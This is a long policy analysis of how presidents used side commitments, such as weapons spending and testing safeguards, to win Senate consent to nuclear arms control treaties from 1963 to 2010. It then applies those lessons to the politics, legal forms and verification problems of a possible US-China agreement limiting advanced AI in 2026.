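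Asked on 18 April how much of a quid pro quo there had been, Clinton said there was "no linkage", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President in Press Availability* (1997). He said Helms had explained the reorganization to him in person the year before, and that he, Clinton, had promised to consider it seriously. But he also said the administration had been working very hard on its own version "especially in the last few weeks". The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported at the time that Helms also denied a connection.

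These denials are hard to accept in full. Helms had put the link in writing in January, and the announcement came just before the vote. Both men had reasons to deny the link, since Clinton would not have wanted to be seen trading away an agency and Helms was still campaigning against the convention. The Arms Control Association described Helms's methods as "hostage-taking" and said he refused to take up the convention until the administration committed itself.

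The same account partly supports Clinton's claim that he favoured the plan on its merits. The State Department had wanted to absorb the arms control agency since he took office, but a Democratic Congress blocked the move in 1993 and 1994. Helms's demand most likely hastened a change that some officials already wanted.

If the concession to Helms was part of a deal, it secured a Senate floor vote on the convention rather than his support. Clinton said he did not expect Helms to vote for the convention, and Helms voted against it. This may explain why the concession had so little to do with defence. A chairman who only has to stop blocking a treaty does not have to convince anyone that it is safe, as an endorser would, so he can ask for anything he wants.

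The administration kept its side of the arrangement. In 1998 Congress passed a law authorising the reorganization, and Clinton submitted the detailed plan on 30 December, according to the State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report Submitted by President Clinton to the Congress* (1998). Helms still chaired the committee, so he was well placed to make sure this happened.

A separate negotiation over the resolution of ratification probably influenced the votes more than the reorganization did. Clinton said in April that his officials had settled 27 of 30 issues to Helms's satisfaction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists as Helms's a condition that withheld half of the regular American contribution to the international body that runs the convention until that body set up an independent oversight office. Shortly before the vote, Clinton (1997) announced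 another agreement, which required a warrant for any involuntary search of an American business. Unlike the reorganization, these conditions answered particular objections to the convention.

### The treaties compared

The table covers the treaties discussed so far. The number in brackets is how many yes votes each treaty received above or below the required two-thirds of senators voting. SALT I appears only as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because the Interim Agreement did not need a two-thirds vote.

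| Treaty and year of vote | President's party | Verification | Side commitment | Main endorsers | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Democrat | National monitoring; unchanged | Four safeguards and Kennedy's letter | Joint Chiefs, Dirksen | 80–19 (+14) |
| SALT I, 1972 | Republican | National monitoring; unchanged | Trident and the B-1 | Joint Chiefs, Jackson | 88–2 (+28) |
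| SALT II, no vote | Democrat | National monitoring; unchanged | About 4 percent real growth in defence spending | Joint Chiefs; Nunn undecided | None |
| Threshold and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties, 1990 | Republican | Renegotiated and strengthened | Revised safeguards, as a declaration | No single senator stands out | 98–0 (+32) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Republican at signing, Democrat at the vote | International inspections; warrants added for involuntary searches | Reorganization of foreign affairs agencies, though both sides denied a link | Former presidents Ford and Bush | 74–26 (+7) |
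| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Democrat | International monitoring and inspections; unchanged | Six safeguards, already policy | Joint Chiefs | 48–51 (−18) |
| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | Republican | None of its own | None comparable | Joint Chiefs, Lugar, Biden | 95–0 (+31) |
| New START, 2010 | Democrat | New inspections | $85 billion plan and missile-defence assurances | Joint Chiefs, Lugar, Corker | 71–26 (+6) |

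A promise decided the SALT I vote only if at least 29 senators would have changed sides without it. For the 1963 vote, at least 15 would have had to switch. Shifts that large could have happened, because a hostile statement from the Chiefs might have moved many senators at once, but there is no direct evidence for them.

A few senators could have changed the outcome in 1997 and 2010. New START would have failed if seven supporters had voted no. Three supporters, Corker, Alexander and Isakson, cited modernization when they explained their votes, though two of them also had other reasons. It is plausible that four more felt the same way or followed these colleagues. New START is therefore the best candidate for a treaty that passed because of a side commitment, but the evidence does not prove that it did.

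The table can also mislead, because presidents promise most when they expect trouble winning votes. Obama made the largest promise, an offer of money, because he was short of votes. His treaty then passed by the narrowest margin of those approved, which could make it look as if promises lose votes.

### Party, Moscow, the military and the public

Party explains much of the pattern. Among Republican senators who voted, support for treaties signed by Democratic presidents fell from 76 percent in 1963 to 7 percent in 1999, and was about a third in 2010. Democrats were more willing to support treaties signed by Republican presidents. Every Democrat who voted on the Moscow Treaty supported it, including those who thought it nearly worthless. A Republican president could therefore draw on the votes of most Democrats as well as those of his own party.

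By that arithmetic, Republican presidents would win large majorities even if senators concluded nothing from a president's hawkishness. Kreps and colleagues think senators do draw such conclusions, and McFaul's recollection supports this, but party loyalty predicts nearly the same votes.

Democratic presidents sometimes won consent easily. In 1967 the Senate voted 88 to 0 for Lyndon Johnson's Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1996, under Clinton, it approved START II by 87 to 4, with 91 percent of Republicans in favour. Johnson's treaty prohibited little that the United States wanted to do, and a Republican president had signed START II. Senators seem to demand more side commitments when a Democrat has negotiated cuts in weapons that hawks value, rather than whenever a Democrat is in office.

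The votes track relations with Moscow almost as closely as they track the president's party. The Senate gave its overwhelming majorities during the détente of 1972, at the end of the Cold War in 1990, and in the friendly period after the attacks of September 2001. The president was also a Republican each time. No Republican in the table asked for a vote during a crisis with Moscow, so nobody knows whether a president with a hawk's reputation could have won consent to SALT II after the invasion of Afghanistan.

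The Joint Chiefs supported every nuclear treaty for which this report gives their position, including the one the Senate rejected and the one that never reached a vote. Their support therefore cannot explain why some treaties passed easily and others did not. But it may have been necessary for passage, and presidents made promises to obtain it in 1963, 1972 and 1979. So a side commitment can matter without directly changing any senator's mind.

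The Pew survey taken before the New START vote found that a majority of Americans favoured the treaty, but two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it. In 1979 public opinion may have influenced the debate over SALT II through the budget, as Carter's staff worried about seeming to buy the treaty with defence money while prices were rising fast.

The comparison has too few cases, and too many causes that changed together, to estimate how many votes a billion dollars buys. It is better suited to ruling out general rules, since one clear exception refutes a rule. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty without a comparable promise, so side commitments are not always necessary. They are also not always sufficient, at least when senators can keep the promised programmes after voting no, because the test ban failed despite six safeguards.

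### Did promises replace verification?

The cases offer little support for the suspicion that presidents used weapons money to get senators to accept treaties they could not verify. The Moscow Treaty had the weakest verification and needed no side commitments, while New START had new inspections and needed the largest ones. In 1990 the government strengthened verification, and the Senate also added safeguards. In 1963 negotiators had already avoided the problem of inspections, by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, before the Chiefs set out their safeguards.

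SALT II comes closest to a trade of weaker verification for more defence spending. Nunn had concerns about verification, but he asked above all for defence spending, and he might have voted for a treaty he thought could not be fully verified if the budget had been large enough. He put spending first because a larger American force offers some protection if the other side cheats, whether or not anyone detects it. But by late 1979 the argument over the brigade in Cuba, which many saw as an intelligence failure, had made senators more worried about detection, and Carter's budget offer did nothing to relieve that worry.

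## Did side commitments cancel the restraint they paid for?

Senator Nunn wanted a larger defence budget in return for supporting SALT II. Senators on the left had already warned President Carter against that kind of bargain. Kreps and colleagues report that George McGovern of South Dakota, Mark Hatfield of Oregon and William Proxmire of Wisconsin wrote to Carter on 2 March 1979, urging him not to violate the spirit of SALT by increasing arms that the treaty did not cover.

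All three senators usually supported arms control, and Carter needed their votes. At about the same time, they threatened on the Senate floor to withhold those votes, according to *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs*, a March 1979 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. They particularly opposed the MX, a large new land-based missile designed to carry about ten warheads. Cuts in land-based missiles that made the MX unnecessary might have won back some or all of their support.

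### A temporary cap and a lasting weapon

Carter's administration had moved the MX missile into full-scale development that February without deciding how to base it, although planners had already found 30 basing methods unsatisfactory. FAS's newsletter blamed the need to placate undecided senators. By September, FAS thought the missile's costs and its effect on the arms race "clearly exceed those of the treaty itself" (*SALT II Agreement Being Denuded of Arms Control Benefits*, 1979).

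SALT II would expire at the end of 1985, before the first MX entered service. The United States would therefore have accepted a temporary limit and acquired a weapon that outlasted it. Even the forces the treaty limited could grow while it was in effect. The group's director, Jeremy Stone, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had about 10,000 warheads ready for use and would have more than 12,000 during the treaty's term. The Soviet Union could go from 5,000 to 10,000.

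Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief negotiator for SALT II, conceded much of this in an interview with the journalist Walter Pincus that May. He said that a president who wants to placate opponents of arms control may adopt weapons "that might otherwise be left on the drawing board". He also said that SALT I probably gave the United States some incentive to develop cruise missiles, because it limited only ballistic missile launchers. So a treaty can redirect an arms race even if no senator demands anything in return for a vote.

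Similar complaints followed New START. Kreps and colleagues note that the left criticized Obama for failing to deliver on disarmament. The treaty's reductions were small compared with the $85 billion plan for the weapons complex. Hans Kristensen, in an older post that accompanies FAS's *The Aftermath*, calculated that in the four years after signing, the United States had removed 215 deployed warheads and Russia 25 under the treaty's counting rules. The American stockpile still held about 4,650 warheads, and the treaty did not require either country to destroy any.

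The Congressional Research Service also expected some supporters of the test ban to object that a promise to sustain the weapons complex indefinitely would make it harder to persuade other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

### How much of a cut can a promise cancel?

Kreps and colleagues expect increases outside a treaty to offset part of a dovish president's cuts. The earlier numerical example shows how large that part could be. The treaty reduces American military effort from 0.25 to 0.12, a cut of 0.13, and the rival goes down to 0.20. The president then promises enough effort elsewhere to win over the endorser, whose U without a treaty is 1.350. If b is the partisan benefit the endorser gives up by helping the president, total American effort m has to satisfy:

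1 − m + 1.2·m/(m + 0.20) = 1.350 + b

| Partisan benefit (b) | American effort after the promise (m) | Share of the American cut cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 13% |
| 0.03 | 0.168 | 37% |
| 0.06 | 0.224 | 80% |

When the endorser cares only about American strength, side commitments cancel about an eighth of the cut. They cancel far more when the endorser is hostile for partisan reasons. In the last row, only a fifth of the announced American restraint remains, but the president would still agree because his U is about 0.987, compared with 0.950 without a treaty.

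Kreps and colleagues add that voters are more likely to notice the treaty than the promises, so the president might keep his reputation for cutting arms. The rival had insisted on an American level of 0.12 and would have more reason to complain.

The example counts all military effort equally, so a dollar spent on seismometers cancels as much restraint as a dollar spent on the MX. It also compares the bargain with each country's forces before the treaty. The proper comparison is with the forces each would have built without the treaty, which is much harder to know.

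### Would the weapons have come anyway?

If the United States would have bought the same weapons without a treaty, the bargain did not cancel any of the treaty's restraint. Even the Federation of American Scientists conceded that the MX might have been just as inevitable without SALT II. But some doves had expected the treaty to make the missile easier to defeat, and Carter undercut them by linking the MX to the treaty. In July McGovern asked whether, to win support for the treaty, the administration would submit a list of weapons it wanted, including the MX, according to The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979).

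The United States deployed the MX in 1986 even though the Senate never voted on SALT II. This only partly supports the reply, because Carter had begun full-scale development of the missile while seeking votes for the treaty, and a large programme is easier to continue than to start.

For New START, the reply holds only if Obama would have asked for the same money without a treaty to pass. That is doubtful because, according to Kreps and colleagues, he described the funds as going beyond the commitments he preferred. But the treaty cannot account for all the later spending, since the largest increases came under Trump. It probably accounted for some of the roughly $15 billion in real growth in the 2010 plan.

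### Would restraint have lasted without a hedge?

Defenders of side commitments also argue that a country will accept a limit, and keep to it, only if it has protection in case things go wrong. The Senate described the 1990 safeguards as protection against "unexpected political or technical events affecting the military balance". If the argument is right, the United States would have refused the treaty, or abandoned the restraint later, if it had not had the safeguards.

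Stockpile stewardship is the best evidence that side commitments can support restraint. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, although the Senate rejected the test ban. Officials could certify the warheads without testing because the laboratories had other ways to examine them. Without stewardship, a laboratory director who doubted a warhead would have had little to recommend except a test. Presidents might still have refused for diplomatic reasons, but they would have faced more pressure to test.

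The safeguard that kept the United States ready to test in the atmosphere is evidence that side commitments did not cancel the restraint. It may have been necessary to win the Joint Chiefs' support, but the United States continued to observe the ban on atmospheric tests after Congress ended the safeguard in 1993.

### What were the limits worth?

Any assessment of restraint also has to include the limits on the Soviet Union. Stone did not admire SALT II, but he called it "something for nothing" for the United States. The Soviet Union would remove 250 missiles and bombers, limit the number of warheads on each missile and accept terms that made its forces easier to monitor. Stone knew of no programme that the United States had wanted but given up in return. *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* (The Press, 1979) reports that Carter made a similar argument in May 1979, when he said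 the treaty would make the American defence effort "more certain and less costly".

This reply holds only if Moscow would have built more without the treaty. In another article from the period, FAS observed that SALT II prevented very little that the two powers actively wanted to do. Doves called it a sham for that reason, but it also meant that the two governments might observe the treaty without ratification, as they largely did into the mid-1980s. If a rival will keep to a limit anyway, a president gains little by making side commitments to win senators' approval.

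The case for New START's limits is stronger. According to *The Aftermath*, both countries planned their new forces around them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped exchanging data, but the State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits, though its 2024 report said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of that year. *The Aftermath* estimates that without the treaty Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines. Nobody knows whether Russia would have done so in 2015, but what it does now that the limits are gone may make that easier to judge.

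Warnke defended SALT II more modestly, saying that arms controllers could not get where they wanted in a single step and had to take a significant one when it became available. This answered the three senators only if the treaty made the next step easier. McGovern tried to ensure that it would. FAS reported that he won approval for a declaration that would have required the administration to make a major effort to control the problems caused by multiple-warhead missiles. This was a promise to the treaty's critics on the left, about further limits instead of further weapons. It never took effect because Carter gave up on a vote on the treaty.

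### Why Moscow seldom objected

Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the spending increases that Carter and Obama offered. They think both governments understood that arms control would spur efforts in other areas, and that they valued treaties for military planning as much as for reductions. A Russian planner who knows that the United States will deploy at most 1,550 warheads can tolerate some spending to replace old ones.

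Moscow's silence about the American budget does not prove that it was content. It was modernizing its own forces and wanted the same freedom for itself. According to Stone, it also had strong political reasons to want an agreement in 1979, so a protest might have endangered the agreement, which it valued more.

The kind of weapon also matters. Warnke thought the Soviet Union saw the submarine-launched Trident missile as a deterrent. But the MX would be accurate enough to threaten missiles in their silos, and about 70 percent of the Soviet strategic force was land-based missiles at fixed sites. Moscow might respond by moving more warheads to submarines, which Warnke would have welcomed. It might also adopt a policy of launching on warning of an attack, which he called dangerous, or copy the American plan to move missiles among many shelters.

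In February 1979, the physicist Richard Garwin explained to a House committee the danger of the Soviet Union copying the American plan, in testimony printed in the March newsletter. The plan would move 200 missiles among about 4,500 shelters and cost roughly $25 billion over ten years. Most of that would go to shelters and development, and only about $3 billion to the missiles. By Garwin's figures, a country that already had the shelters could expand from 200 missiles to 1,600 for about $11 billion more. If the Soviet Union built such a system, it could abandon the treaty and fill the empty shelters within weeks. The United States could hardly object to the Soviet Union building one, because it had insisted on its own right to do so.

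A rival is therefore most likely to object when a side commitment threatens the forces the rival has kept or shortens the other side's breakout time, which is how long that side would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to leave or violate the agreement. Missile defence raises the first concern. After Obama gave the Senate his assurances, Russian leaders kept saying in public that they would respond to better American defences. The finding by Kreps and colleagues concerns spending increases, so it does not cover missile defence.

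Stored warheads raise concern about breakout. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that New START ended because of Washington's declared readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). He apparently meant the warheads that the United States could return to its missiles. His explanation is self-serving, because Russia has a similar reserve. The treaty also allowed only one extension, which the two presidents had used in 2021, so the question was whether to keep its limits informally.

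### New START expires

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on American or Russian strategic weapons for the first time since 1972, according to *The Aftermath*. Moscow had offered in September 2025 to observe the numerical limits for another year without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently gave no formal answer before the treaty expired.

In October 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the situation "extremely dangerous" and asked for urgent talks. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, a Vietnamese report based on Russian state media, adds that Washington wants any new agreement to include China. China has refused to join while its arsenal is so much smaller.

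On 11 November the members of a Russian-led military alliance expressed regret that nobody had put Moscow's proposal into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Blinova (2026) reports in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* that Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping then agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement does not cap any weapons. The older test-ban treaties still prohibit atmospheric tests and underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons.

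Congress is still funding modernization. It provided $20.38 billion for the weapons complex in fiscal year 2026, nearly three times the 2011 request without adjusting for inflation. That figure excludes the Pentagon's new missiles, submarines and bombers. A July 2025 law also provided $62 million for work after 1 March 2026 to reopen submarine launch tubes that the Navy had closed, four on each submarine, to comply with New START.

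The United States could also put more warheads on its existing missiles. *The Aftermath* estimates that its land-based missiles could carry at most 800 warheads, up from 400, and that its submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500. Corker pointed out in 2010 that the modernization money would also serve about 3,500 warheads outside the treaty's limit on deployed weapons. The plan therefore helped maintain the reserve that the United States could now draw on. But the reserve existed before the plan, and the United States would probably have kept much of it without the plan. Adding warheads to all the land-based missiles would also require people and money that the delayed modernization programme can hardly spare.

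In 1963 Kennedy promised that the United States would stay ready to test in the atmosphere. That readiness faded from 1976 onwards, though the Limited Test Ban Treaty survived. By contrast, the programmes promised for New START have continued after the treaty ended.

### A test for any side commitment

The amount of money is a poor guide to whether a promise cancels restraint. It is more useful to ask what the money buys:

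- **Expansion:** more of the capability that the treaty restricts, either at once or as soon as the treaty ends.
- **Substitution:** another way to get the same military result.
- **Insurance:** protection if the restricted capability is lost, or if the other side cheats or leaves.

Whether a side commitment cancels a treaty's restraint depends on what the treaty is supposed to restrain. Underground tests cancelled almost none of the 1963 treaty's benefit if its purpose was to stop fallout, but most of it if the purpose was to slow the development of new warheads, because they were a close substitute for the tests it banned. Kennedy could defend the treaty as a way to stop fallout while satisfying the Chiefs that warhead development would continue.

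| Side commitment | What it mainly bought | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Vigorous underground testing, 1963 | Substitution | Cancelled most of the limit on warhead development, but little of the reduction in fallout |
| Readiness to test in the atmosphere, 1963 | Insurance | Little, though prompt readiness shortened breakout time |
| The MX, 1979 | Expansion | Would have added accurate warheads to the class of missile that most worried both sides |
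| Stockpile stewardship, 1995 | Insurance | Probably helped the moratorium on testing to last |
| Renewal of the weapons complex, 2010 | Insurance, with some expansion | Little while the treaty lasted; helps to maintain a reserve that the United States can now deploy |
| Missile defence in Europe, 2010 | Substitution, in Moscow's view | Gave Russia a reason to keep or add offensive weapons |

Insurance is the hardest of these to judge, because the same warhead can replace a faulty one or add to the deployed force. The difference lies mostly in how many warheads are available and how quickly. A factory that can replace a defective warhead within a few years gives the other side little reason to worry, but thousands of finished warheads stored near half-empty missiles give it much more. A president who wants the restraint to last can promise the factory and offer to reduce the reserve as the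 factory starts operating. The 2010 bargain did not include this exchange.

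## Whose consent would an AI restraint deal need?

A deal to limit the development of advanced AI would restrict private companies as well as armed forces, so a president would have to satisfy more people than Kennedy or Obama did. No such deal existed as of late November 2026. The United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of dangerous incidents, but they had not signed any agreement to limit its development, and no AI treaty with China was before the Senate.

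### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to the talks at a summit in Washington in September. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

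Even that channel would need new rules inside each country. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one alerts the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions. This understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to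 define "major military action".

The understanding covers how armed forces use AI and leaves companies free to build more capable systems. Bessent called the race a separate matter and said of the American lead, "We must stay ahead," as Frudd reports in *Bessent* (2026).

Trump still opposes slowing AI, though his language has softened. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. He told a Fox News correspondent that he would accept reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

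On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is domestic, not an agreement with China, and it gives the Senate nothing to vote on.

### The Senate after the midterm elections

From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, according to CBS News (2026). Democrats also won the House (The Indian Express, *US midterm election results 2026*, 2026). If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat supports a treaty, it will need 11 Republican votes. Democrats will also run the Foreign Relations Committee, so they could delay a treaty they disliked, as Jesse Helms did under Clinton.

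Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any treaty in the next two years would have to come from him. If he kept all 44 Republicans, he would need 23 Democrats. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged him to seek an AI agreement with China and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). With their votes and all 44 Republicans, he would still be six votes short.

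He could probably find six more, since Democrats voted for the Moscow Treaty in 2003 even when they thought it nearly worthless. But the 17 senators also asked for "technological verification" of any agreed terms, in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Some of them might refuse a treaty without it.

### Treaty, statute, executive agreement or political commitment

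A president could also avoid the two-thirds rule. The third column assumes that every Democrat in the new Congress supports the deal.

| Form | Votes needed | Republican senators needed | How a later president could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | 11 | Give notice under the treaty's terms |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each house, but usually 60 senators to end debate | 4 | Give notice, though laws passed to carry it out remain until Congress repeals them |
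| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None for the agreement itself | None | Give notice, without asking Congress |
| Political commitment | None | None | Stop observing it |

Approval by both houses is attractive because it would need the votes of four Republican senators rather than 11, and Nixon used this route for the missile freeze of 1972. It would also give House members a vote. In the nuclear cases, the House could refuse to fund a promise it had not made. If House leaders had helped to negotiate the promise, they might feel more obliged to pay for it.

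The last two forms are easier to agree to than to carry out. A nuclear treaty mainly limits what a government does with its own weapons, whereas an AI deal would have to bind companies that have not signed it. Kreps and colleagues note that international agreements that avoid formal ratification may still need legislative majorities to implement their terms. A president who promised Beijing that no American company would train a model above a certain size would need the legal power to stop a company from doing so.

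Existing law gives the president some of that power. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic in a letter to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release. Dodge and Hochberg call the letter's language very vague and say it was unclear whether the controls covered the models, their use or both. Companies would probably challenge a permanent limit based on such a letter.

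Relying on existing law might also conflict with the rule that militarily significant arms limits need a treaty or a new act of Congress. A cap on training commercial models is not obviously a limit on armaments, but it could be seen as one because the same models can find weaknesses in an enemy's computers. A president who defended the deal to senators as vital to national security would make it harder for his lawyers to claim the rule did not apply.

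The deal's legal form also matters to China. If the next president can drop the deal on his first day in office, China may offer less for it or prepare for its end. A treaty does not remove that risk, because a president can withdraw from one too. A statute regulating AI companies would last longer, although a president who disliked it could enforce it weakly.

### The armed forces and the committees

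The armed forces want more AI, and on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand their use of AI and drones. If a deal limited the models available to that command, the Joint Chiefs could set conditions for supporting the deal, as they did with the test ban treaty in 1963. They would have less reason to worry about the Shenzhen understanding, because commanders already expect to approve major operations themselves.

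Some members of the Armed Services Committee have begun to take positions on AI. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, and to protect soldiers' own skills. Frudd reports that neither has passed.

The intelligence committees would have to judge whether the United States could catch China cheating. They would need to study data centres and software as closely as the Senate Intelligence Committee studied nuclear test monitoring before the 1990 vote, but without anything like the decades of seismic records available then. The Commerce Committee, which has played no part in the nuclear cases, would also be involved because an AI deal would affect industry.

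### Companies with money at stake

Kreps and colleagues warn that their argument may not carry over to issues with commercial winners and losers. Few interest groups work on nuclear arms control, and most of those care about ideas rather than profits. In trade, companies that stand to gain or lose lobby Congress and supply it with information. More groups then require compensation, and the president has less of an information advantage over senators.

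In the earlier numerical example, a safe treaty was worth about 0.08 to the president, and he gave up 0.02 of that to win the endorser's support. If three companies or industries could also each block the treaty, and each demanded 0.02, he would have nothing left to gain.

Their interests would also conflict. AI developers with the best models might welcome a freeze that kept rivals behind, while developers still catching up would have more to lose. Chip makers would sell less under a cap on computing power, but they could sell more if the same deal reopened the Chinese market. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, might have to report on their customers.

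Sales of American chips to China have already divided Trump's cabinet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured them, as did Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Bessent was more hawkish. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The second-tier H200 is still the best chip Nvidia can sell to China under licence, and China has ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

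A dovish president could benefit from losing his information advantage. If senators can learn from company engineers how capable the systems are and how a limit would work, his motives matter less to them. But those engineers know far more about American models than about secret Chinese projects, and their employers have reasons to slant the evidence.

Senators would also learn less from a company's demands than from an endorser's. In the model, a hawkish senator who endorses the treaty in return for a small concession reveals that the rival will probably comply. If a chip company asked for a billion dollars, senators would learn only how much it expected to lose in sales, and that loss would be much the same whether China complied or cheated.

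### Who could vouch for an agreement?

An endorser for an AI deal would need to understand both the technology and Chinese compliance, and few people are known for expertise in both. The Senate has not dealt with advanced AI for long enough to produce many specialists like Senator Kyl.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has worked on AI legislation for several years and was one of the 17 who wrote to Trump. Her support would influence Democrats but do little to persuade doubtful Republicans, because she already wants an agreement. Kelly might have wider influence on military questions. The closest match to Kyl or Sam Nunn would be a Republican on the Armed Services or Intelligence committee who has been tough on China, but no Republican signed the letter.

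Company leaders know the technology best. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans might lose control of much more capable systems. He called for researchers to change course, which falls short of endorsing a treaty with China. Senators would also ask what Meta stood to gain, and they would have more reason to believe a company that supported a limit likely to cost it money.

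The Joint Chiefs could vouch for limits on military use but would need outside help to judge commercial models. Government scientists who test those models could provide it, as the weapons laboratories did for the test ban. In 1999 opponents of the ban discounted the laboratory directors because they worked for the president, and opponents of an AI deal would suspect these scientists for the same reason. A panel of experts from several companies, with access to intelligence on China, might be more persuasive than any of them alone.

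### Do hawks and doves follow party lines on AI?

The 17 signatures suggest that Democrats are more willing to seek limits, as they were on nuclear weapons. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But most Democratic senators did not sign the letter, and senators may write to a president of the other party partly to pressure him.

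Republicans disagree about how to be tough on China. One senator may favour faster American development and also want to stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, while another may see those sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. Voters do not divide neatly along party lines either. WGCU reports that midterm voters in both parties opposed unrestrained growth of data centres, though their opposition has more to do with noise and pollution than with China.

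Trump might therefore have some of Nixon's advantage. He has told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", so if he proposed limits, senators could infer that he had strong reasons. They would be less likely to infer this if they suspected he wanted a trade deal or another summit, and some hawks already think he underestimates Beijing. Dodge and Hochberg complain that his 2025 security strategy treated China mainly as an economic problem.

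In the nuclear model, actors doubt whether the rival will comply but agree on what the weapons do. Senators also disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to limit, and a senator who thinks it is not would see little benefit in a deal even if China complied fully. Delay also matters more for AI, because companies would keep building while the Senate argued, whereas a rejected treaty in the model leaves both sides where they were.

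### The case against signing

Michaela Dodge, a defence researcher, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, think no AI treaty with China could work. They write that Beijing supports international controls because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts and companies would enforce the rules at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China followed them. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

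They also reject the comparison with weapons that inspectors can count, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing attack without any physical change to inspect. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and skilled people, and have the United States develop AI as fast as it can. According to a footnote in their article, Anthropic's AI model Claude largely wrote the section on verification, and the two of them edited it.

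Their alternative, denying China the chips, has a similar weakness. They report that Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. They take this as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but it also shows how hard it is to keep the chips from China. If the government learned to track chips closely enough to do that, it would have part of what it needs to verify a cap on computing power. Their best reply is that American companies would still be free to advance under an imperfectly enforced export control, but not under an imperfectly enforced treaty.

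*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, takes a milder position, supporting talks and crisis channels but opposing the signing of any binding limit. It cites two precedents. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the powers planned their fleets around agreed limits, which left the others at a disadvantage when Japan withdrew in 1934 and built freely. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest germ-weapon programmes in history.

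The naval case involved open withdrawal, which the other powers might have prepared for. The biological case is closer to what Dodge and Hochberg fear. But the convention had no inspections, so it is better evidence that leaving out verification is dangerous than that limits on AI can't be verified.

### Which objections could a promise meet?

A side commitment could answer the naval objection, because the United States controls how well it prepares for the other side to leave the deal. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs insisted on that kind of protection, in the form of readiness to resume atmospheric tests. Side commitments could also address fears that the armed forces would fall behind in uses of AI that the deal permitted, or that companies would bear the whole cost.

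Better American intelligence would partly address the worry about secret cheating. It might expose a large hidden data centre, but it would not help much if violations leave nothing to observe. A senator worried about undetectable violations needs either evidence that verification works or a stronger right to inspect, which only Beijing can grant.

No promise would satisfy someone who is certain that China will cheat and that nobody will notice. In the earlier example, an endorser who knew the rival would cheat demanded enough to undo the whole American cut. The complaint that a freeze helps the country in second place is about the treaty's terms, so a president would have to negotiate different limits to answer it.

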